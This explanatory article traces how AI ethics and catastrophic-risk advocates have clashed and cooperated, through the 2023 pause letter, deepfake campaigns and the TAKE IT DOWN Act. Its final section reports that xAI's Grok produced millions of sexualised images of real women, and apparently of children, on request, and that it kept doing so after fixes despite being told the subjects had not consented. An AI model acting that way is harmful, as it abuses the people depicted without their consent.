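# AI incidents that united ethics advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates

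## The two camps and how far apart they stood

Ethics advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates have long pressed governments and companies to restrain artificial intelligence (AI), and they have spent much of that time arguing with each other. Ethics advocates work on harms AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance, exploitation and sexual abuse imagery. Catastrophic-risk advocates work mainly to prevent mass death or loss of human control from advanced AI. The two camps compete for press attention, money and space in legislation. A few incidents still united them, above all the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots and the creation of sexual deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made sexual images or videos of real people who never consented. How much those incidents changed depends on how divided the camps were beforehand and on who belongs to each.

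### What each camp fears and blames

The academic fields behind the two camps are usually called "AI ethics" and "AI safety". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the stereotype of each field in order to challenge it, but the stereotypes are a fair place to start. The stereotypical ethics advocate worries about discrimination, inequality, mistreated workers and environmental damage. In this view, the causes are social, because AI reflects and amplifies existing prejudices and unequal structures, and developers could act otherwise and should answer for what they build.

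The safety camp worries about a powerful system whose goals diverge from human interests, possibly to the point of causing human extinction. It sees the cause as mainly technical, because nobody knows how to write complicated human aims into code precisely enough. In this view, developers have some freedom, but geopolitics and competition between firms push them forward. Many in the safety camp also draw on effective altruism and longtermism, both of which stereotypical ethics advocates reject. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism gives people in the far future the same moral weight as people alive now.

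Bristow and colleagues trace much of the conflict to a disagreement about probability. Catastrophic-risk advocates generally think that continued development will eventually produce autonomous systems that nobody can control. Ethics advocates put the chance of that close to zero for the foreseeable future. This difference affects how urgent each side considers the matter, where it thinks money should go, and whether it believes the other side is arguing in good faith. People who consider uncontrollable AI a fantasy see a campaign against it as free publicity for the companies, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. Those who think it likely may see work on biased algorithms alone as neglecting a much larger danger.

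The two camps also agree more than the stereotypes suggest. Both think technology companies neglect their responsibilities, blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support many of the same policy proposals. They can therefore support the same bill for different reasons, without changing their forecasts of the future.

### Groups outside the two camps

Bristow and colleagues argue that there are more than two camps. Their examples of other identities include open-source developers, security professionals, libertarians and people who want faster AI development. The list omits child-safety groups, which did much of the work after the deepfake and chatbot cases. Such a group may have no position on facial recognition or superintelligence. If it counts as an ethics advocate, then any child-protection bill backed by a catastrophic-risk group counts as an alliance of the two camps,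 even when nobody who works on bias or surveillance was involved.

Digital-rights groups, which defend free speech and privacy online, should be counted separately for a different reason. They often side with ethics advocates against surveillance. But they may oppose a law that makes platforms take down images or check users' ages, even when ethics advocates support it because they want the images removed. Their opposition is then weak evidence about whether the two main camps agree.

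Seven organisations recur in these disputes. The Future of Life Institute is a catastrophic-risk group whose *Our mission* page describes its aim as steering technology "away from extreme large-scale risks". ControlAI has the narrower goal of getting governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, meaning AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. It has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. Common Sense Media is a child-safety group that rates films, games and apps for parents and lobbies for laws on children's use of technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a digital-rights group whose civil liberties team works on free speech, privacy, transparency and surveillance.

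The Tech Justice Law Project, which works with litigators and policy advocates to hold technology companies to account, belongs with the ethics advocates. Its spring 2025 court calendar listed *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against a chatbot company, alongside *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, a suit against a facial-recognition company. Its founder, Meetali Jain, began her career representing people detained after the September 11, 2001, attacks and organising in communities under surveillance and racial profiling, according to Tech Justice Law's *Meet Our Team*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy is nearer the ethics advocates because it campaigns for AI laws that protect democratic rights, but its president, Marc Rotenberg, signed the 2023 pause letter, the catastrophic-risk camp's best-known text.

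Encode is the hardest group to place in either camp. It grew out of Encode Justice, a student movement whose chapters were allies of the Electronic Frontier Alliance, a network of local groups linked to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). EFF described the students at the time as a movement for "safe, equitable AI" and listed algorithmic bias, misinformation and democratic erosion among the challenges. Encode now warns in a single sentence of bioweapons, harm to children, eroded liberty and AI that escapes human control. It backed the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act against deepfake pornography and formally sponsored California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced AI to be open about their safety measures. This makes it a broker organisation, one that connects the two camps by working with both. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, so when both groups sign the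 same letter, their signatures are not fully independent evidence of broad support.

### The pause letter of 2023

The quarrel became public news in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check compliance. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks to tell real media from synthetic, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

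By early May it had more than 27,500 signatures. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute.

The letter's first footnote lists twelve works in support of the claim that AI poses profound risks. The list is alphabetical and begins with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. It argued that large language models string words together from statistical patterns without understanding them, and it warned about the biases and costs of ever larger models. The paper is a founding text of the ethics camp, but Bender, Gebru and Mitchell objected to the letter that cited it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than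 GPT4". She said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and pushed "a set of priorities and a narrative on AI" that served the institute's supporters. She called ignoring harms already under way "a privilege that some of us don't have". Gebru and Bender criticised the letter on Twitter.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, thought the letter left out the market power of Google and Microsoft, the threat to creative workers and the companies' inflated claims about their products. She said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training* that the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" by dwelling on hypothetical and long-term risks.

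The letter's proposals for liability, audits, watermarks and new regulators could all have come from an ethics advocate's programme, which makes the dispute a little odd. Its opening questions even mention propaganda and lost jobs before nonhuman minds. Most of the anger was about how the letter described the problem and who was behind it. But critics also objected to the substance of its central demand, because a ban on training future models would leave every existing model in use and do nothing for people whom deployed systems were already hurting.

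Not everyone kept to their camp. Later that year, Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed a joint statement on AI harms, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Alondra Nelson, one of the former White House advisers involved, cited a working group that considered both "present-day harms" and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" urgent.

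### Whether talk of extinction distracts

Myers West's complaint is a version of the distraction argument, which is that talk of extinction draws attention, money and political effort away from the people AI is harming now. The editors of *Nature* made the same case in June 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes their editorial, quotes their claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

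*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into two premises: talk of extinction has certain effects, including more hype and investment in AI, and those effects pull effort away from present harms. Either premise could be false. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm, in which case the alarm did not cause the investment. More investment also need not mean less attention to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues do grant that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms.

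In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) treats whether attention comes in a fixed amount as the central question. Häggström is a Swedish mathematician who signed the pause letter and places himself mostly on the safety side. He describes AI safety and AI ethics as neighbouring fields within a larger subject, the consequences of AI for society. If the attention available for that subject is fixed, any attention safety gains is taken from ethics. If alarm about safety makes people care more about the whole subject, some of the new attention spills over to ethics, which may end up with more than it had. Häggström cites a preliminary look at 2023 in which ethics work gained attention and resources in the months after the letter, though too much else happened that year to attribute the gains to the letter.

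*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Everyone then rated AI's dangers and benefits. Across the three studies, the questions covered what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

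Headlines about extinction raised participants' estimates of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first study they raised the perceived capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points, and in the third they produced a smaller rise that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

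One result gave only weak support to the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction (adjusted p = 0.051). This was a single borderline effect among 69 preregistered hypotheses, and the larger third study did not replicate it; the estimate there was 0.11 points upward and indistinguishable from zero. Respondents in the third study also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and AI more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read.

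The study shows less than its title suggests. People reading headlines can worry about two things at once, but ethics advocates mostly complain about foundation budgets and legislative committees' time, which are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

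The catastrophic-risk camp may have more trouble than the ethics camp getting the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. This gives catastrophic-risk advocates a practical reason to take up harms to children, whatever they think of the ethics camp. Readers cannot tell from a press release whether advocates do so out of conviction or as a tactic.

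### Two measurements of the divide

Two studies have tried to measure the separation among researchers, since quarrels between prominent people on Twitter are a poor guide to whole fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes papers with whom. They used keywords, then a language model, to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled authors by the vocabulary of their papers and linked those who had written together. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp.

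The 83.1% figure probably obscures a large middle group. The network contains only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had used the vocabulary of both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stay within ethics. These figures yield exactly 83.1% if the count has no mixed category, because for each collaboration across the line there are then about 2.8 inside safety and 2.1 inside ethics, or 4.9 out of 5.9. The calculation therefore probably either dropped the mixed authors or assigned them to one side. Roytburg and Miller's measure of distance suggests a smaller divide. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connect, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random.

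The abstract adds that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the underlying results are for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors sit on 88.1% of the shortest paths from one camp to the other. With shuffled labels the share is still 86.4%, because a few prolific authors sit on most of the shortest paths in this network whichever camp anyone belongs to. The concentration is real, but it has very little to do with the split between ethics and safety in particular.

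In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers treat each other's ideas. They gathered 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from a collection of safety research, and excluded 19 that had no full text available. A language model scored the rest from 1 to 4 on engagement, which is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and integration, which is how far it joins the two fields' concerns in one framework. The combinations of high and low scores give four modes.

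| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What such a paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Keeps to its own field | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | Sets the other field's topics beside its own without taking up its arguments | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Works on a shared problem and keeps the remaining disagreements in view | 59 |
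| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Argues with the other field in order to discredit its framing | 32 |

Disengagement covers 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this mode as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot show whether anyone refused. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and a paper on how a model copes with noisy data has little reason to. Most of the disengagement is probably ordinary specialisation. The classification is also somewhat imprecise. The researchers' scores at first agreed only moderately with the scoring model's (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgments.

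Of more than 3,500 papers, 32 are openly hostile to the other field. 1.48% of ethics papers confront the safety field, while 0.34% of safety papers confront the ethics field. This fits Häggström's impression, which he had not expected to form, that calls for the other side to leave the debate come overwhelmingly from ethics advocates. The two fields connect over values, such as whose preferences an AI system should learn. None of the 59 papers that bridge them deals with making models robust against attack, a standard topic of safety research.

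Both studies covered only academics, not campaigners. Writing a paper together takes months and a common method, but two lobbyists can testify for the same bill without ever having read each other's work. The low rate of collaboration between the camps in journals and conferences therefore does not predict a low rate in legislatures. It does suggest that when the camps appear together in public, they have seldom done much work together.

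### Degrees of convergence

For campaigners, the evidence of convergence is signatures, testimony and registered support, meaning an organisation's formal position on a bill as listed in the legislature's own analysis. Convergence is weak when both camps condemn the same incident, because condemning it is easy and they may hold opposite views of who is to blame. It is stronger when both sign the same text or back the same bill, since each then accepts wording and allies it might not have chosen. It is strongest when they stay together on the next issue, after the incident that first united them is no longer their reason to cooperate.

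At every level, the signatories must include both an ethics advocate and a catastrophic-risk advocate. A letter signed by Common Sense Media and ControlAI would not be enough. The pause letter does poorly on this test because, although Rotenberg signed it, Mitchell, Gebru and Bender publicly rejected it. The divide looked less severe only a year later, when Bristow and colleagues counted an open letter for restrictions on sexual deepfakes among their examples of collaboration between the two camps.

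## Sexual deepfakes, from the 2024 open letter to the Grok scandal

*Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* appeared on 21 February 2024, eleven months after the pause letter. According to The Hill, its lead author was Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, best known for work on how AI could cause human extinction. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, funds the corporation that runs the letter's website. Because the catastrophic-risk camp led the writing and funds the website's operator, the letter is evidence of an alliance only if ethics advocates also signed it.

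Deepfakes were in the news at the time. In October 2023, more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. In January 2024, explicit AI-made images of Taylor Swift drew millions of views, and New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged them from voting in the primary.

### What the letter asked for

The letter defines deepfakes as AI-generated voices, images or videos that are non-consensual or grossly misleading and that a reasonable person would take for real. It excludes slight alterations, as well as harmless entertainment or satire that people can easily recognise as synthetic. The definition covers a fraudster's cloned voice and a fake campaign speech as well as sexual images, although the letter's list of reasons begins with pornography.

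The 2024 open letter called on governments to criminalise all deepfake child pornography, even when the children are fictional, and to set criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or knowingly helps to spread them. It also called for laws requiring software developers and distributors to prevent their products from making harmful deepfakes, and holding them liable if their safeguards are too easy to get around. The clause on fictional children goes further than American courts have allowed. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real child, although obscene material of that kind remains illegal.

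The letter opens with the more general concern that AI, as many experts have warned, "could cause significant harm to humanity if not handled responsibly", and that AI's ability to imitate real people makes its impact greater. This is as close as the letter comes to mentioning catastrophic risk. A preface to the list of reasons says that signers may have different motives and may not agree with everything below. Unlike the pause letter, Critch's letter let people endorse the proposals without endorsing anyone's description of the problem.

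### Who signed

The letter had just over 400 signatures when the first reports appeared and more than 850 two days after its release, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024). The total later reached 1,655.

Signers from the catastrophic-risk camp included Tallinn, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio and Russell had both signed the pause letter, and BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio co-signs statement calling for new laws to combat deepfakes* reports that Bengio had also signed the one-sentence statement on extinction of May 2023. Signers from the ethics side included Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal research on the harm its products did, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who writes about the power of technology companies. Leaders of child-safety groups signed as well.

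Some of the other signers are hard to assign to either side. The Decoder's *AI researchers' open letter demands action on deepfakes before they destroy democracy* lists the Microsoft researcher Jaron Lanier, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker has long dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity, so he agreed with Bengio about deepfakes but not about extinction. Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI also signed.

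Joy Buolamwini's signature would be the strongest sign of support from the ethics camp. She is central to that camp, having founded the Algorithmic Justice League and shown that commercial facial-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. One version of the letter's press release names her as a signatory, but another omits her, as do the lists in Silicon UK, The Decoder and BetaKit, so her signature is best treated as unconfirmed. Those three reports also don't mention Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell or Emily Bender, the best-known critics of the pause letter.

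The letter therefore brought the camps together, but unevenly. Several of the most famous catastrophic-risk advocates signed it. The confirmed ethics advocates among its signatories came mainly from the movement to hold social media companies accountable, which had taken little part in the quarrel over the pause letter.

### Liability along the supply chain

The phrase "supply chain" came with a detailed policy attached. Miotti and Wasil (2024), in *Combatting deepfakes*, set it out for ControlAI. They describe four links:

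1. A model developer trains a system that can generate images or voices. Only a few groups have the money and skill to do this well.
2. A model provider makes the system available, sometimes after altering it to produce better deepfakes.
3. A compute provider rents out the hardware on which developers build models and users run them.
4. A creator uses the model to make a deepfake. Some apps take less than 30 seconds, so billions of people could do it.

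Their argument rests on this chain having a few companies at the start and billions of possible creators at the end. Police cannot watch all those people, many of whom are teenagers, and victims often never learn who made an image. A law aimed at the companies has far fewer targets, and it can apply before an image exists.

Miotti and Wasil would make creating or spreading a deepfake a crime and let victims sue. Developers, model providers and compute providers would be liable for negligence unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent abuse. Developers would have to stop their models from producing sexual deepfakes, show that users could not easily undo the safeguards, and guarantee that their training data contained no illegal material. The training data requirement responds to a 2023 finding of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a huge image collection used to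 train Stable Diffusion and other popular models. The organisation behind the collection withdrew it after the discovery, but no law had required it to check the images for illegal material.

Model and compute providers would have to watch for abuse and cut off abusers. Miotti and Wasil compare this to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify their clients' identities and report suspicious transactions. They also cite makers of satellite-navigation chips, who must make the chips stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them to guide weapons.

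Catastrophic-risk advocates want much the same duties for all dangerous models. If a future system could help somebody build a biological weapon, they would want its developer to test it before release, its provider to control access, and the owners of large computing facilities to know who was using them. Miotti and Wasil had published two papers in 2023, one on extinction risk and one on a treaty to cap the computing power used for AI. A deepfake law would establish the principle that developers are responsible for what other people do with their models, and later laws could extend it.

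Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, was open about this strategy. In TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*, an interview from January 2024, he describes deepfakes and artificial general intelligence as two instances of a more general problem. He proposes starting with deepfakes "because this is a very politically popular position". He also asks for an international agreement to limit the size of AI training runs.

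Ethics advocates had their own reasons to like supply-chain liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their choices cause. The alternative is to prosecute individual users, often schoolboys, while the firms that sell "nudify" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs, keep operating. Ethics advocates had also worried about what goes into training data long before LAION-5B's contents came to light.

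The proposal would be hard to enforce because people usually can't tell from an image which model made it, so it is difficult to sue the right developer. Leahy argues in TIME that liability works even when most offenders escape, because developers consider the risk of being caught when deciding whether to publish a tool. That is plausible for a large company with assets to lose, but much less so for an anonymous programmer abroad.

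The other weak point is the effect on open models, which anyone can download. Miotti and Wasil contrast OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, which users reach through an interface that lets the company filter requests and ban people, with DeepFaceLab, which runs on the user's own computer, where its makers cannot monitor or recall it. They want access to go through interfaces like DALL-E's. People who download a model can usually remove its safeguards, so a rule against safeguards that are "too easily circumvented" would make it a serious legal risk to release any capable image model openly. Many catastrophic-risk advocates would welcome that, but open-source developers and some academics would object. The paper does not address this objection, though it answers others about free speech, watermarks and existing law.

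### The Campaign to Ban Deepfakes

Individuals signed Critch's letter, while the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, which also started in February 2024, recruited organisations. Their support is stronger evidence because an organisation commits its name, its staff and sometimes its members' money. The Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* lists ControlAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, as supporters alongside the National Organization for Women (NOW), Equality Now, Plan International, the Women's Media Center, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Encode Justice. The women's organisations count as ethics advocates here because they work on sexual abuse imagery, but they were new partners for the institute and had not been among the critics of the pause letter.

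Members of the alliance described the problem differently in public. *US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes* (Cumming, 2024) quotes the actor Ashley Judd, a victim of sexual deepfakes, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president. Judd blames the ease with which society sexualises women and girls, while Tegmark speaks of a growing threat to society that gets worse as AI becomes more capable. They agree only on the remedy, which is to make AI companies liable along with the people who create and distribute the images.

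Cumming also quotes polls in which 84% of respondents wanted companies held liable for AI models used to make fake political content. The polls he cites asked about politics and fraud, so they do not measure support for liability over sexual images, though there is little reason to expect that support to be lower.

The institute made the same point in technical papers. *Disrupting the Deepfake Pipeline in Europe* (Tsalidis, 2024) examines the European Union's new directive on violence against women, which makes it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake if serious harm is likely (Article 7) and to aid or abet this (Article 11). Tsalidis argues that a company whose model generates such images could be guilty of aiding, at least in member states where a corporation can commit a crime. She presents this ambitious reading as the broadest one available. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommended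 Amendments to Legislative Proposals on Deepfakes* criticizes one American bill because its penalty for offering a cloning service starts at $50,000 per violation. Releasing the service would apparently count as a single violation however many deepfakes people made with it, so a large developer could treat the fine as a minor cost.

ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* claims the support of 64 British legislators and describes the coalition as "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". It says the group's own campaign ran from December 2023 to June 2024. ControlAI's next listed campaign, which began in March 2025, is about superintelligence. These dates fit Leahy's description of deepfakes as a first step, but they don't show that the group's concern was insincere, since it worked on the subject for six months and a small group has to choose its projects.

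### What the Take It Down Act requires

Congress passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* in April 2025, and President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May. The Senate approved it unanimously and the House passed it 409 to 2, according to Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025).

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is authentic or a "digital forgery", meaning one made or altered with software that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real image. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed what is shown in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher either intended or caused harm. The maximum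 sentence is two years in prison. For images of minors, prosecutors must instead prove an intent to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse sexual desire, and the maximum is three years. Threatening to publish is also a crime.

Separately, websites and apps that mainly host user posts must let people report intimate images of themselves. A valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details, and a statement that the person believes in good faith that the image was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces these duties, which took effect on 19 May 2026.

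The TAKE IT DOWN Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether its removal rule covers deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), an analysis for members of Congress, notes that the criminal part names "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". A court could infer that Congress left forgeries out of the removal rule, but the more natural reading is that the rule covers them, because the Act defines forgeries as a type of intimate visual depiction.

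The Act places no duty on the companies that make image models, and it does not make it an offence to create a deepfake or sell software that creates them. Of the three demands in Critch's letter, Congress adopted a version of the penalties for people who spread deepfakes. It left out supply-chain liability, which had interested the catastrophic-risk camp most.

### Who backed it

The broadest coalition formed around Encode's *Coalition Letter DEFIANCE and TAKE IT DOWN* (2024), which 34 organisations sent to House leaders on 5 December. The letter also supported the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make and share sexual deepfakes of them. The Senate had passed both bills, but the House passed neither before the session ended. Supporters tried again with Americans for Responsible Innovation's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Coalition Letter* (2025), dated 25 March, which had 13 signatories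 and covered only the Take It Down Act. The group, a Washington advocacy organisation that works on both present and future risks from AI, organised the campaign with Encode.

| Kind of group | Signed in December 2024 | Signed in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | Center for AI Policy, AI Policy Institute | None |
| Broker organisations | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
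| Ethics advocates | Electronic Privacy Information Center, Center for AI and Digital Policy, Public Citizen, UltraViolet, Equality Now, Tech Oversight Project | Public Citizen, NOW, Tech Oversight Project |
| Child-safety groups | Common Sense Media, Parents Who Fight, #HalfTheStory and others | Common Sense Media |
| Victims' groups | Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network (RAINN), Sexual Violence Prevention Association, Joyful Heart Foundation and others | RAINN, Sexual Violence Prevention Association, Joyful Heart Foundation and others |
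| Others | American Principles Project, Software & Information Industry Association and others | American Sunlight Project, a consumer group |

The December letter is the best evidence that the two camps united over deepfakes. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for rules against catastrophic AI, and the AI Policy Institute commissions polls on the public's fears about it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has fought government and commercial surveillance since the 1990s. These groups accepted the same wording on two bills, even though neither bill addressed dangerous models.

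Even so, the two catastrophic-risk groups were a small part of a long list. In its press release, Encode (2024) celebrated an "unprecedented alignment" of children's advocates, anti-exploitation experts and technology policy specialists, but did not mention fears of losing control of AI. By March, both catastrophic-risk groups were no longer on the list, and neither were the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and UltraViolet. This is weak evidence of a split, because short letters often go out in a hurry and a group may not sign one even if its views haven't changed.

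Child-safety groups and the industry provided much of the remaining pressure. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* describes a letter from more than 185 organisations, led by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and another from companies that included Meta, Google, Amazon and X Corp. Companies had little to lose from the bill, which required them to run a complaints process but did not regulate their AI models.

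### The objections to the takedown rule

Digital-rights groups opposed the Act, or at least its removal rule, but almost none objected to punishing people who publish such images. EFF's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Will Censor Legal Speech Without Helping Victims* objects that platforms would have to remove flagged content within 48 hours even though nobody has to verify that it is an intimate image published without consent. Williams (2025) reported in *Free Speech Advocates Express Concerns As TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes* that journalists, artists, ordinary users and makers of legal pornography could lose lawful posts as a result.

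The Act's incentives support this complaint. A platform is immune from claims over removing a lawful image if it acted in good faith and the circumstances made the publication look unlawful, but it faces FTC enforcement if it wrongly leaves an image up. A company with thousands of requests and two days to decide will tend to delete. The Act also gives the person who posted the image no way to appeal.

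The objectors also worried about encryption. On services with end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the provider cannot look for an image that somebody reports. EFF warned that companies might abandon encryption to comply. The Act exempts email but has no explicit exemption for private messaging. In a letter of 4 April, the Internet Society's *Fix the TAKE IT DOWN Act to Protect Encryption* (2025), civil society groups and security experts asked for an amendment, but Congress passed the bill without one. The advocacy group Public Knowledge said Congress had got the law only "half right" and called the flaws "clear and fixable".

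Trump gave the critics a third argument in a speech to Congress. Boing Boing's *Congress passes non-consensual image ban Trump says he'll use to censor critics* (2025) reported that he said he would "use that bill for myself too", because nobody was treated worse online. The remark may have been a joke, but it shows why groups that distrust the government disliked giving the FTC a new power over what platforms remove. Thomas Massie, one of the two House members who voted no, called the bill "ripe for abuse", according to Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*.

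Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, defended it as narrowly tailored and said that its "reasonable person" test kept it within the First Amendment, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. That test limits what counts as a criminal forgery but does little about false or mistaken removal requests, which were the main objection.

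In its March coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation addresses the removal rule more directly. It argues that intimate images published without consent are not protected speech, and that a victim who cannot remove an image in its first days online may have to chase copies across hundreds of sites. It also says the rule follows the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, under which platforms have removed pirated material on request for more than 25 years. The comparison is only partly apt, because the copyright law lets the person who posted something contest its removal and makes people who knowingly send false notices liable for damages, and Congress copied neither protection. The group also says that publishers must intend to cause harm, but for images of adults, the Act's harm requirement is also met if harm results without that intent.

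The supporters have the better case on the criminal part. The Congressional Research Service notes that the highest courts of six states have upheld similar laws against free-speech challenges. But those laws had no removal rule, so the decisions offer little guidance on the contested removal rule here.

Public Citizen and NOW supported the Act, while EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union criticised it. Catastrophic-risk groups had little to do with either side, so the dispute did not divide them from the ethics camp. It did show that once someone has to draft a remedy, an alliance formed around victims can lose the groups that care most about speech and surveillance.

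### Grok's sexualised images

X Corp., which had endorsed the Act, owned the social network X and had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in March 2025. Users of X could prompt xAI's chatbot Grok by naming it in a public reply. From late December 2025, large numbers of users replied to photographs other people had posted and asked Grok to put the woman in the picture in a bikini or transparent underwear. Grok often generated the image and posted it in the same thread, where the woman and her followers could see it. Some of the people in the pictures were children.

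The most widely quoted estimate, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, is that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January. Roughly 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The center's researchers extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images Grok produced on X in that period, using an AI tool to help identify photorealistic sexualised images of people. A more cautious count by the *New York Times* found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

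Both figures depend on what counts as sexualised, and many of the images showed people in swimwear or underwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also did not examine the requests behind the images, so its total includes an unknown number of images of invented people and of users who had altered pictures of themselves. Three million is therefore an estimate of all sexualised images, and the number of non-consensual deepfakes was lower by an unknown amount, though still very large.

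On 9 January xAI began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in replies on X. The British prime minister's office said this merely made creating unlawful images a premium service. Five days later X said it had stopped Grok on its network from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block such images in places where they were illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after these changes still obtained sexualised pictures of colleagues, including when they told the chatbot that the people pictured had not consented.

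Governments responded faster than they usually do. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images. On 26 January, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which sets out the duties of online platforms in the EU.

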